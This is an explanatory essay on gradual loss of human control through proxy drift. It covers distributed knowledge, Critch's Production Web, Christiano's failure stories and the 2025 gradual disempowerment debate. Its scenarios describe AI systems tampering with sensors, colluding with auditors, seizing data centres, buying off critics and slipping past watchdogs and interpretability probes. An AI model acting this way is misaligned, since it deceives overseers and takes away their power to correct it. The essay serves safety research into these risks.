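# When a measure stops tracking reality and no single AI system knows it

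## What it means for a system to know that a measure has failed

Gradual loss of control is a scenario in AI safety in which people lose influence over their institutions step by step rather than in a sudden takeover. In many versions, companies, agencies and parliaments hand more of their decisions to AI systems, which push up the numbers those institutions use to judge their success, and the numbers slowly stop reflecting what people wanted. Researchers disagree about whether anybody would know. Some argue that the failure can arise from interactions among many AI systems, people and markets, so that no single model contains the knowledge that it has happened and a researcher who examined one model's internals would find no sign of it. Others reply that a capable model working inside such an institution would still work out what had gone wrong. The disagreement depends on what it takes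 for a measure to fail, and on what it takes for a group, or one of its members, to know that it has.

### Proxies, gaps and drift

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands for an outcome people care about and cannot measure directly. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, lists familiar examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. Suppose a school district wants children to read well, so it rewards schools whose reading scores go up. For some years scores and reading ability rise together, because teaching children to read is the obvious way to raise the scores. Then schools find easier ways, such as drilling the question formats and cutting the library hour, and scores keep climbing while reading stalls. The gap is the difference between the proxy and the real outcome, and drift is the widening of that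 gap over time. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Neth examines a mathematical model of this, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The model describes the state of the world as a list of features, all of them good to have. True value depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Under these assumptions, a process that converges on the highest possible proxy score drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level, because moving resources from those features to ones the proxy includes would raise the score.

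That result does not by itself show that people end up worse off, as one of Neth's examples illustrates. There are two goods, x and y. True value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the budget allows any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to x of about 4.25 and y of zero. If a society started with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to about 4.25. In both cases, the proxy rises throughout and ends at the same number. Somebody who watches only x cannot tell whether true value rose or fell, because it also depends on y.

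### Loss of control without a takeover

*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies this pattern to a whole society. It offers an alternative to the stock image of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard. Its first part argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as getting someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person work out whether they should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the advantage that measurable goals already have. In the post's examples, reported crimes fall faster than actual crime, and wealth on paper grows faster than control over resources.

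In Christiano's account, people will try to harness this power by building proxies, but the proxies will stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies end up profiting mostly through manipulation, theft and the capture of their regulators. Police forces create a false sense of security and hide their failures. Investors own ever more valuable shares, while their advisers wrongly persuade them that their money is changing the world. For a while, people notice these problems and fix the measures. But this gets harder as the system grows more complex, until that job also goes to optimizers with a measurable target of their own.

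Christiano's post describes in detail how this would feel to people living through it. Many ordinary people would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, but educated people would sincerely disagree about it, because people really would be getting richer for a time. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Looking prosperous is one of the measured goals, so the usual signs of trouble are under the same optimization pressure as the other measures. Christiano expects there may never be a moment when most people agree that the failure has happened. A 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" is entirely about this kind of slow loss.

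In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo doubts that politics rewards measurable goals as strongly as the scenario requires, since politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP. In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that the intermediate stage is unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation.

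Shulman's objection assumes that a person or a machine can tell that there is something to undo. In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that videos of the world would still look fine to human raters at that stage, and that recognizing the deep problem would require engaging with facts "beyond human comprehension". In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described the most likely risk as a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. Both remarks leave open the possibility that an AI system understands them, in which case people could question or inspect that system.

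Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, can recover only what a model encodes, however. One of their tools is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. If one model in the school district has concluded that the scores are misleading but does not report it, a good enough reading of its internals would expose the conclusion. But if forty models each hold a fragment of the evidence and none has drawn the conclusion, even flawless inspections of all forty would find no model that has noticed the gap. Better tools for reading models, or more honest models, would help in the first case, but in the second somebody has to bring the fragments together.

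### Three meanings of "know"

The word "know" covers three things that have to be kept separate here. Holding evidence means having access to a fact that bears on whether there is a gap between the proxy and the outcome. Representing the gap means having an internal state that encodes the conclusion that the proxy no longer tracks the outcome. Reporting the gap means telling someone who could act on it.

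A school librarian who notices that ten-year-olds with excellent scores cannot follow a chapter book holds evidence of a gap between the scores and reading ability, even if she concludes nothing from it. If she compares what she saw with the published scores and concludes that they no longer track reading, she represents the gap. She reports it if she tells the superintendent, but not if she tells only her husband, who has no say over the schools. These steps don't always happen in that order or within one person. A clerk can forward the library's records without thinking about reading, and the superintendent can draw the conclusion from them.

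Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, mostly uses "know" in the first sense. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes its concept of knowledge as an "external, information-based notion". An outside analyst ascribes knowledge to a component based on the information it has, whatever it does with that information. The standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995), says it is useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. It also notes that its definition fits a perfect reasoner, who has every conclusion that follows from its premises. Such a reasoner would represent the gap whenever it held enough evidence of it, but a person or a language model can easily hold the evidence without representing the gap. For example, a model may have both the library records and the test scores and never compare them.

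### What a group knows

The textbook defines knowledge using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent cannot rule out every world except the true one, so a set of worlds remains possible as far as it can tell. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every world in that set, and learning something shrinks the set.

For a group, the open worlds are those that no member can rule out. If one member can exclude a world, the group can exclude it. Write K_i for the set of worlds that member i leaves open, given how things actually stand. A group of n members has distributed knowledge of a fact exactly when the fact holds in every world in the intersection

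K_1 ∩ K_2 ∩ … ∩ K_n.

In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither of them knows whom Bob loves. But Bob loves Susan in every world consistent with what both of them know, so together they have distributed knowledge that he loves Susan. A group can therefore have distributed knowledge of a fact that none of its members knows.

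This kind of knowledge is hypothetical. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, stress that the members need only be able to learn the fact by combining their information, whether or not they ever do. Groups often fail to combine it, including groups of AI agents, as Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) found in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Logicians also disagree about what combining means. The most common definition, the intersection definition, lets members merge their information by any means, even by merging databases or neural networks. A stricter definition counts only what they could tell each other in sentences of the logic. In the examples below, every member can state what it has seen, so the two definitions agree.

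A group can have distributed knowledge of the fact "there is a gap and none of us knows it". If the members pooled their information, they would learn that this had been true, but it would no longer be true because they would now know about the gap. Galimullin and Kuijer call distributed knowledge backward-looking because it concerns what was true before anyone spoke. So a set of AI systems can, without contradiction, jointly have the information that a measure has failed while none of them knows it.

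### Two systems and a matching pair

The purest case has only two systems. System A sees a bit x and system B sees a bit y. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. There is a gap exactly when x and y differ. Computer scientists call this rule parity, or XOR.

For example, suppose an exam board owns two banks of questions and sets each year's reading test from one of them. A is a tutoring system, and x records which bank the pupils practised on. B is a system used by the board, and y records which bank the board left unused. If x and y differ, the pupils practised on the same questions that appeared in the test, so their scores overstate how well they read.

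Suppose x is 0 and y is 1, so there is a gap. The four possible worlds, written with x first, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A has seen that x is 0, which leaves 00 and 01. There is a gap in only one of these, so A's probability for a gap is 1/2, the same as before it saw anything. B has seen that y is 1, which leaves 01 and 11, so B is also at 1/2. Only 01 is in both sets, so if A and B combine what they have seen, they are certain whether there is a gap. The same is true for any values of the bits.

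*Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) uses an example with the same structure, in which each of two firms knows only whether it is profitable, and the event in question is that both are profitable or neither is. Information theory can measure this effect. Parity is the canonical case of synergy in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012). Each input alone carries 0 bits of information about the answer, but the two together carry the full 1 bit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes this kind of measurement as a general test for AI systems. It splits what several sources reveal about a target into unique information (available from one source alone), redundant information (available from more than one) and synergistic information (available only from the sources taken together). In the parity case, all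 the information is synergistic.

A's internals contain no information about whether there is a gap. A probe could read x from them, but x is equally likely to be 0 either way. Only somebody who also had y, and thought to compare the two, could use x to detect the gap.

### Four systems and a threshold

Parity is an extreme case, and most real evidence counts for or against a gap. Suppose four systems each see one fair, independent bit, and there is a gap when at least three of the bits are 1. Each bit might stand for a small warning sign in one part of the school district. Of the sixteen equally likely combinations, four have exactly three 1s and one has four, so the prior probability of a gap is 5/16, or about 31 percent.

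If a system sees a 1, the gap exists when at least two of the other three bits are also 1. This is true of four of their eight combinations, so the probability of a gap rises to 1/2. If the system sees a 0, all three of the others must be 1, and the probability falls to 1/8. One model's internals could now contain a trace of the gap, but it would be weak, because one bit supplies only about 0.12 of the roughly 0.90 bits of information needed to settle the question. Even with no overlap, the four contributions would add up to about 0.50, so at least 0.40 can come only from combining them.

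The trace can also mislead. When exactly three bits are 1, there is a gap, but the fourth system has seen a 0 and considers a gap less likely than before. An alarm that sounded whenever any system's probability of a gap reached 1/2 would go off in fifteen of the sixteen combinations, only five of which involve a gap.

Pooling also works differently under the two rules. The table extends parity to four systems, with a gap whenever the number of 1s is odd, and lists every probability that a pool of each size could reach.

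| Systems that pool their bits | Parity of four bits | At least three 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 or 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0, 1/4 or 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Under the threshold rule, pooling only some of the information can help. Two systems that compare notes may reach a probability of 3/4, and three may be certain. Under parity, three of the four systems can tell each other everything and still learn nothing about whether the measure has failed. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a general trade-off, in which redundant information survives the loss of a part and synergistic information is fragile. They add that components which are perfect copies of one another, or perfectly synchronized, can supply only redundant information. Inputs therefore matter for AI systems. A thousand copies of one model reading the same file hold no more evidence than one copy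 does, but two copies that read different files can be in the position of A and B.

The outcome also depends on what the systems report. In the threshold case a probability is enough, because an estimate of 1/2 reveals that the system's bit is 1 and an estimate of 1/8 reveals that it is 0, so a listener who collects all four estimates can recover the bits. In the parity case A and B can announce "one half" to each other forever and learn nothing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who exchange probabilities may not reach the answer they would have reached by exchanging their evidence. They also proved that almost any small change to the set-up removes such failures.

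Parity shows why. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. A's estimate is now 0.51 if it has seen a 0 and 0.49 if it has seen a 1, so announcing the estimate reveals A's bit, and B can work out the answer. This is a reason not to use pure parity as a model of real institutions, where nothing is balanced so exactly. The imbalance is less help to anyone inspecting A alone, because A's bit carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about the gap, and a monitor would have to treat an estimate of 0.51 as a warning.

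In both examples, every system held evidence of the gap, but no single system had concluded that there was one, so none could report it. In real institutions, members hold overlapping evidence, some of them conclude that there is a gap, and some of those don't tell anyone. Each case therefore raises three questions: who held evidence, who concluded that there was a gap, and who reported it to someone who could act?

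## The Production Web story and the argument drawn from it

The Production Web is a story about an economy that stops serving people while its output keeps growing. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, published it on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful AI-equipped parties instead of one. Critch tells several versions of the story. In all of them, humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. It would take a further argument to show that no single person or machine knew what was happening.

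### From management software to a closed economy

In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build management assistants. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let it direct their staff and even settle some conflicts among them. It spreads through almost every industry and takes over management jobs, sometimes including the chief executive's. Companies that don't adopt it become less competitive, so the remaining companies adopt it too.

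The most automated firms close deals fastest, and a small economy develops among them. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a web that can run without any outside company. One firm writes an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

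Each firm now behaves roughly as if its goal were to maximize production in its sector. Its behavior actually comes from a mass of trained parameters that nobody can read, left over from the early years of the software boom. People buy large quantities of goods at very low prices. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they would have audited. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Antitrust lawsuits fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who seem to be doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms then use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and finally the oxygen in the air.

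In this story, output and low prices are proxies for people's long-term welfare. The proxies look good for most of the story, and people discover the gap between them and their welfare too late. The story leaves open what the machines knew during the years when the boards were unsure.

### A process that does not depend on who runs it

Critch varies the story to show how little the details matter. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind, and the story ends the same way.

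These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it keeps going when something disturbs one part of it, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters which agent carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front picks the route, and the people in front may change several times. Changing the whole group's mind might be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain such behaviour better than the choices of particular firms do.

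In the Production Web, competition keeps the process moving in the same direction. It rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, whoever is responsible. If a government shut down one of the firms or corrected its software, the pressure would remain and another firm could take over its role. Critch accepts that the disaster can also be described as the sum of many agents' actions, and he compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. The description based on agents suggests giving every agent a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while the one based on competition suggests reducing the competitive pressure. He thinks both remedies are valuable and both may be necessary.

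### From causes to knowledge

All of this is about what causes the disaster. A conclusion about what anybody knows requires additional premises. The argument below is a reconstruction that does not appear in Critch's post.

1. The gap is a relation between what many systems jointly produce and an outcome on which nobody scores any of them.
2. Each system sees only a slice of what the others do and of how people are faring.
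3. Training rewards a system for modelling only what helps its own score.
4. The systems pass each other proxies, such as prices, orders and production targets, and no direct evidence of how people are faring.
5. Therefore, no system represents the gap.

Critch argues that no single agent is the cause, which is different from claiming that no single agent knows. Neither claim implies the other. No single driver causes a traffic jam, but a helicopter pilot overhead can see all of it. A single leaking pipe can cause all the damp in a building even if each resident knows only that one wall is wet.

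The premises have some appeal. Software that runs a construction firm needs to forecast the price of steel, and its score does not improve if it also checks whether the new houses make anyone's life better. At best, then, the web as a whole would have distributed knowledge of the gap. But the second premise supports the argument only if the evidence really is scattered, because a single slice that revealed the gap would be enough for the system that had it. The argument depends most on the third premise, since without it a system with plenty of data might compare the measure with reality anyway.

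Arithmetic from Critch's comments under his post helps the argument. Objecting to the treatment of nearly aligned systems as perfectly aligned, he pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is not. Suppose each decision in the web preserves 99.99 percent of what people care about. After ten thousand decisions, about 37 percent is left, and after a million, practically nothing. Each loss is so small that the system responsible could reasonably ignore it. However, this assumes that the losses compound and that nobody corrects any of them. A system that knew the rate of loss and the number of decisions could also calculate the total loss itself.

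### The premises against Critch's own text

The fastest version of Critch's story fits the premises poorly. A company launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software, which developers use to build automated organisations that make deals and keep a share of the profits. Within ninety days, many of these organisations can model human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably. They also do "detective work" to infer private information. One of them sets up anonymous news sites and releases true facts about companies to make those companies more willing to deal, and others copy the method. Another builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars or yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Eventually three of the organisations divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a conflict.

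The second premise fails for these systems, because anything that can negotiate over the surface of the planet has information about far more than a slice of the economy. The third is also doubtful, because the systems' success depends on anticipating what people would object to. An organisation that pays people not to complain has a good reason to find out what they would complain about, although predicting that homeowners will resist a fall in prices is not the same as concluding that production no longer tracks human welfare. On the fourth premise, the systems bargain in ordinary language, which can carry any kind of evidence, but they have no incentive to share it, because private information is part of how they make money.

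The argument fits the slower versions better, at least in their middle years, when the question is whether the firms serve people or appease them. It fits the endings less well. The web includes utility companies, and software that manages a water supply would presumably notice, without pooling information with other systems, that drinking water was running out. In the version with automated banks, some people even conclude from the evidence they have that the web should be shut down, and they ask the right officials to do it. Their request makes no difference, because governments find no way to shut the web down short of civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

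In the comments, Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that was aligned with its board would not just discuss the situation with the board. He allowed that the dynamic might be invisible to the machines as well as to the people, but found it hard to say why without understanding the dynamic better. This comes close to the argument for distributed failure, but Critch gave a different explanation. He wrote that by then the board would have told the automated chief executive to act faster and stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. It might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

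That warning is a forecast of drift, not a report of an existing gap. Still, a machine that could give it would understand how the gap would arise. Once the meetings stop, the machine also has fewer chances to tell anyone what it has learned. Critch called the outcome a bargaining failure.

In another comment, Critch imagined a subculture that values efficiency above everything else and grows within a society with better values. Its growth is too subtle to prompt rival leaders to meet, and each advantage it gains is too small to attract a regulator's attention. A gap might widen this way without anyone noticing. But Critch added that the subculture would have an incentive to trick the others into believing it would not take over, and deliberately tricking them requires somebody to know the truth.

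Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the story needed many systems. She wrote that its machines were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not pursue the goals of their own users or owners. Christiano agreed. He considered it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps a board content with each decision while moving ever further from what the board wants. He also thought that competition alone would work too slowly to push human values aside. He estimated that if the average party saves and reinvests 99 percent of its income and one party saves only 95 percent, the second party's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is nearer a third.) On this view, something has gone wrong inside individual systems, so an inspector would have something to look for in each. But a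 system can depart from its owner's wishes without representing that it does so, and the inspector might then find no sign of the departure.

### Christiano's corrupted sensors

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which resembles the Production Web but has a very different ending. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and their work becomes too complicated for people to assess, so people judge the systems by results. At first this goes wrong in ways people can catch. An investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it look reassuring. People respond by penalizing any fraud that later comes to light, and they add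 more cameras, more satellites and auditors to check the other auditors.

This works for a while, because the systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually discover. But in the end the systems make discovery impossible. Machines plant security flaws in the sensors, disrupt communications and seize the data centres, where they replace the training data with endless good news. Every report is then excellent, even though people are dead or powerless.

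A system cannot tamper with sensors on purpose without modelling the sensors and the world separately. To decide to tamper with a camera, it has to predict what the camera would otherwise record and what it will show instead, so it has to represent the gap between the two. A cruder system might learn the same trick by trial and error, breaking a sensor because its score rose the last time one broke. But Christiano explained in the comments that each of his machines searches for plans whose results people will judge to be good in hindsight, so it has to forecast what people will see.

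Not every machine in the story needs this knowledge. Software that schedules deliveries to a factory can work without any information about cameras, and Christiano had no firm opinion on whether the machines coordinate explicitly. But at least some of them have to represent the gap between the measure and reality, so a researcher who could read the right models well enough would find it. Christiano also described every one of his machines as misaligned, rejecting the idea that they are individually aligned and fail only because of how they interact.

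That includes the watchdogs, AI systems that people train to look for danger. Some always raise the alarm and others always give reassurance, depending on their training, and eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Christiano wrote that an aligned watchdog would explain how the sensors might fail and which policies could prevent it. One reader asked why a security system would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot would have to be one that didn't look clearly bad to people even after somebody had pointed out all the catches. In his story, people can go without a useful warning either because no AI system gives an honest one or because they can't recognize it.

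### Would an honest adviser give the warning?

Carl Shulman, who had also objected to Christiano's 2019 post, argued in the thread under Critch's story that honest AI systems would prevent such a disaster. His argument depends on one-to-one alignment, where an AI system reliably tries to do what the one person or institution it serves wants. The alignment only has to be good enough that a government's own AI would not blatantly lie about humanity's coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would then tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI was likely to kill them and everyone else.

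Those leaders would have the means to respond. Shulman put the US economy at more than $20 trillion, the combined economies of the US, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Such powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

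The numbered argument does not cover Shulman's adviser, because the adviser is not one of the systems that run the web. A government can ask it about the whole economy and give it access to many slices at once, and it has to understand the situation to answer well. (The same idea came up in the 2025 debate, when David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, credited Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that agents aligned to one person or organisation would start working on the problem for them.) But such an adviser is difficult to train. People can check a forecast of steel prices against what happens, but they can't check a judgement that the economy has stopped serving them in the same way, because they can't measure that outcome. If they train the adviser on answers that they find convincing, they may get one of Christiano's watchdogs. Shulman's argument assumes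 that somebody has solved this problem.

Critch asked how confident Shulman was that American and Chinese cultures would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman answered that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even after aligned advisers had warned them, though he thought this unlikely.

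Jesse Clifton, who has written a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, offered a counterexample in which nobody lies or knowingly gambles. It builds on another story in Critch's post, the Flash War. In that story, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons and stand ready to retaliate with everything they have, until a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In Clifton's version, the leaders leave most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems mean well but are not very competent at this. They commit to retaliating at the slightest trigger, tell their leaders about it and sincerely convince them that this is the best strategy. When something triggers retaliation, either the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene or they decide that the systems are still their best hope.

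Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over so much, and so irreversibly, to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, but that should not surprise leaders, because the AI would have told them how likely it was.

Clifton was less sure, because leaders who have seen a system outperform people in many fields may assume it is just as good in this one, and competition may lead them to skip the tests that would show otherwise. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Clifton added that leaders might judge their systems correctly only if researchers had already built the necessary simulations and the tools for examining how one AI reasons about another.

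Their disagreement is about how uneven a powerful AI's abilities can be. If Clifton is right, honest advisers might give no warning, but that would not make the numbered argument correct. The systems he describes all make the same mistake, so combining their evidence would not reveal the danger and might only make them more confident. A researcher who read every system's internals would find no forecast of disaster, just as with scattered evidence, but the remedy would be a better forecaster.

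## The 2025 debate on whether AI advisers would warn us

Shulman and Clifton were arguing about governments that might trust AI with their weapons. The question of honest advisers came up again in January 2025, this time about a slower danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Critics answered that people would simply ask their AI systems where things were heading. Most replies to those critics accept that the systems could tell them.

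### What the paper says about noticing

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP and pay for labor about 60 percent, so an economy that neglected people would run short of customers and workers. Governments funded by taxes on their citizens have more reason to keep them educated and productive than governments funded by oil revenue. Institutions have always depended on people, so the importance of this dependence is easy to miss. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, the dependence would fade, and institutions could drift away from what people want without anybody choosing it.

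Meanwhile, official figures such as GDP and crime rates could improve even as they became worse proxies for how well society serves people. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay wealthy and GDP grows quickly, but a rising share of economic activity goes into things that serve no human purpose, such as vast computing infrastructure. A government run largely by AI could report less crime, less petty corruption and better public services while its citizens lost the ability to change its course.

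*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes new measures to detect people's loss of influence, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. It acknowledges that many institutions have no outside reference point to measure against. New measures can also mislead because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, figures on AI adoption don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A team whose AI writes all of its code may have lost control of its work, or it may just be getting more done.

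The paper's summary asks whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answers "Not necessarily". The explanation that follows is mostly about why they might fail to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which people might otherwise use to protect their jobs. This would obstruct even people who had noticed everything. The reasons people might not notice are spread through the rest of the paper: the statistics look healthy, the economy may become too complex for people to follow, checking one AI system's decision may take another AI system, and some harms may be hard to imagine in advance.

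These are limits on what people can see, and the paper doesn't argue that AI models would share them. Its closest claim is that drift can happen while every AI system successfully does what its local goals specify, but that concerns what the systems pursue, not what they know. A system that manages a company's deliveries exactly as instructed could also understand what such companies are doing to the country. Two of the paper's remedies, better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for people's interests, would be of little use if no AI could foresee the problem.

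### The adviser reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under the paper's announcement. He argued that if researchers achieved one-to-one alignment at little extra cost, people would train AI systems to give advice and ask them what different ways of running a government or a company would lead to. If the systems predicted that one of these would leave people with no power, people would choose another. He specified that the systems had to be wise as well as aligned, and he allowed that problems that require many parties to cooperate might turn out differently. One of the paper's authors later agreed that the paper had not dealt with his objection directly.

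The reply holds only if four things happen. An AI system competent enough to help run an institution has to model the world well enough to foresee what the institution will do to people. Somebody with power has to ask it, it has to answer honestly, and the person who asked has to act on the answer. If the system can't foresee the outcome, inspecting its internals will reveal no warning. If it answers dishonestly or people ignore it, the conclusion exists inside the model, and somebody could in principle read it there. The case where nobody asks is less clear, because a model with all the evidence and the skill to interpret it may never work out an answer that no task requires.

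Greenblatt argued that people would ask AI for advice out of self-interest. Shareholders, board members and ministers would want to know whether a change in how their organization worked would make them lose power. He accepted that some people might use AI to delude others, but he did not accept that organizations would delude the very powerful people in charge of them before those people asked for advice. Those in control would also want the AI running an organization to be honest at least with them. They could then vote for a change of course, and if a few organizations still went wrong, everyone else could take them to court.

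He thought this could work even without much cooperation. If each person's AI can invest and bargain as well as anyone else's, people who own property should keep roughly the share they started with. He worried more that a few people would gain power over everybody else. In a later post, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposed making AI developers give outside companies deep access to their models, so that those companies could adapt them to different users' interests. A citizen would then not have to rely on the developer's own version for honest advice.

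Another commenter shared much of this view, expecting that makers would probably align AI systems well enough to prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements, so owners and politicians would stay aware of what their systems were doing. The commenter was not very confident, and saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them. One of the paper's authors doubted that owners are aware even now, writing, "I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing".

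### Leaders who don't ask or don't listen

Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimated how much control individuals have today, because presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead. They get status, money and some power in return for keeping the state strong or the company growing, usually without realizing they are making this trade. Kulveit argued that institutions, not individuals, will develop and deploy most AI systems, so the systems will serve institutional goals.

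He also imagined what might happen if somebody did ask. The adviser politely confirms that the country is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. But it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and overseers aligned with the government are watching it. It offers mental health advice instead. This adviser knows about the problem and reports it, but doesn't help the person who asked to act on it.

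Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, had a more general reason for doubt. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI that tries to satisfy unwise people's preferences won't make them wise. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists, and by Byrnes's account they would all have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. Chávez didn't ask, or didn't listen. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result if Chávez had been able to consult AI systems.

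His other main example was from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when US officials made it illegal to test people for the virus. This was obviously a bad idea, even without an AI to point it out. But junior officials ask what the standard procedure is, and senior officials ask which decision is least likely to embarrass them. A perfectly honest adviser could answer both questions correctly without anyone discussing whether the ban made sense.

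Byrnes also argued the other side, that developers could build an AI that gave more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection than to their wish to leave cherished beliefs alone. But such a system would be changing people by design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they remain in control of it, and developers who were not yet wise would have to choose to build it. A commenter suggested that it might be enough for some people to listen, since they would keep their share of influence and could help others. Byrnes answered that this fails for problems that need nearly everyone's cooperation. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race to the bottom continues.

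*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person advised by an AI that can only talk. At each step, a weight ε sets how much of the person's behavior follows the AI's messages rather than what they would have done anyway. Following the advice today raises ε tomorrow. The model defines a person's power as what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says, so they lose control as the adviser gains influence, though they don't feel the loss. Someone who regularly asks for warnings about drift could therefore become less able to resist a bad adviser, even if every warning so far had been good.

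*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar decline in institutions. Institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, and each time they bypass it, they become less able to exercise it. Eventually, people still have formal authority but lack the expertise to contest the AI systems' decisions. They would also struggle to tell a sound warning from a false one.

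### When stopping to ask costs too much

Another participant in the discussion with Greenblatt thought competition would make the advice useless, because once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that waits hours or weeks for people to think will lose. In the participant's simple model, two teams of people and AI systems compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. The participant predicted that team A would survive, but its people would no longer be in power.

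Team A's AI could know from the start that its people would lose control. They didn't ask about that, and a warning would not change what they had to do to survive the week.

Greenblatt saw no reason to assume that only one team could survive, and he thought team B should ask its AI to make the people themselves as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's AI does and still let its people decide how to use the gains. B's only extra burden is keeping its people alive, which he considered tiny, so B should win nearly half the time.

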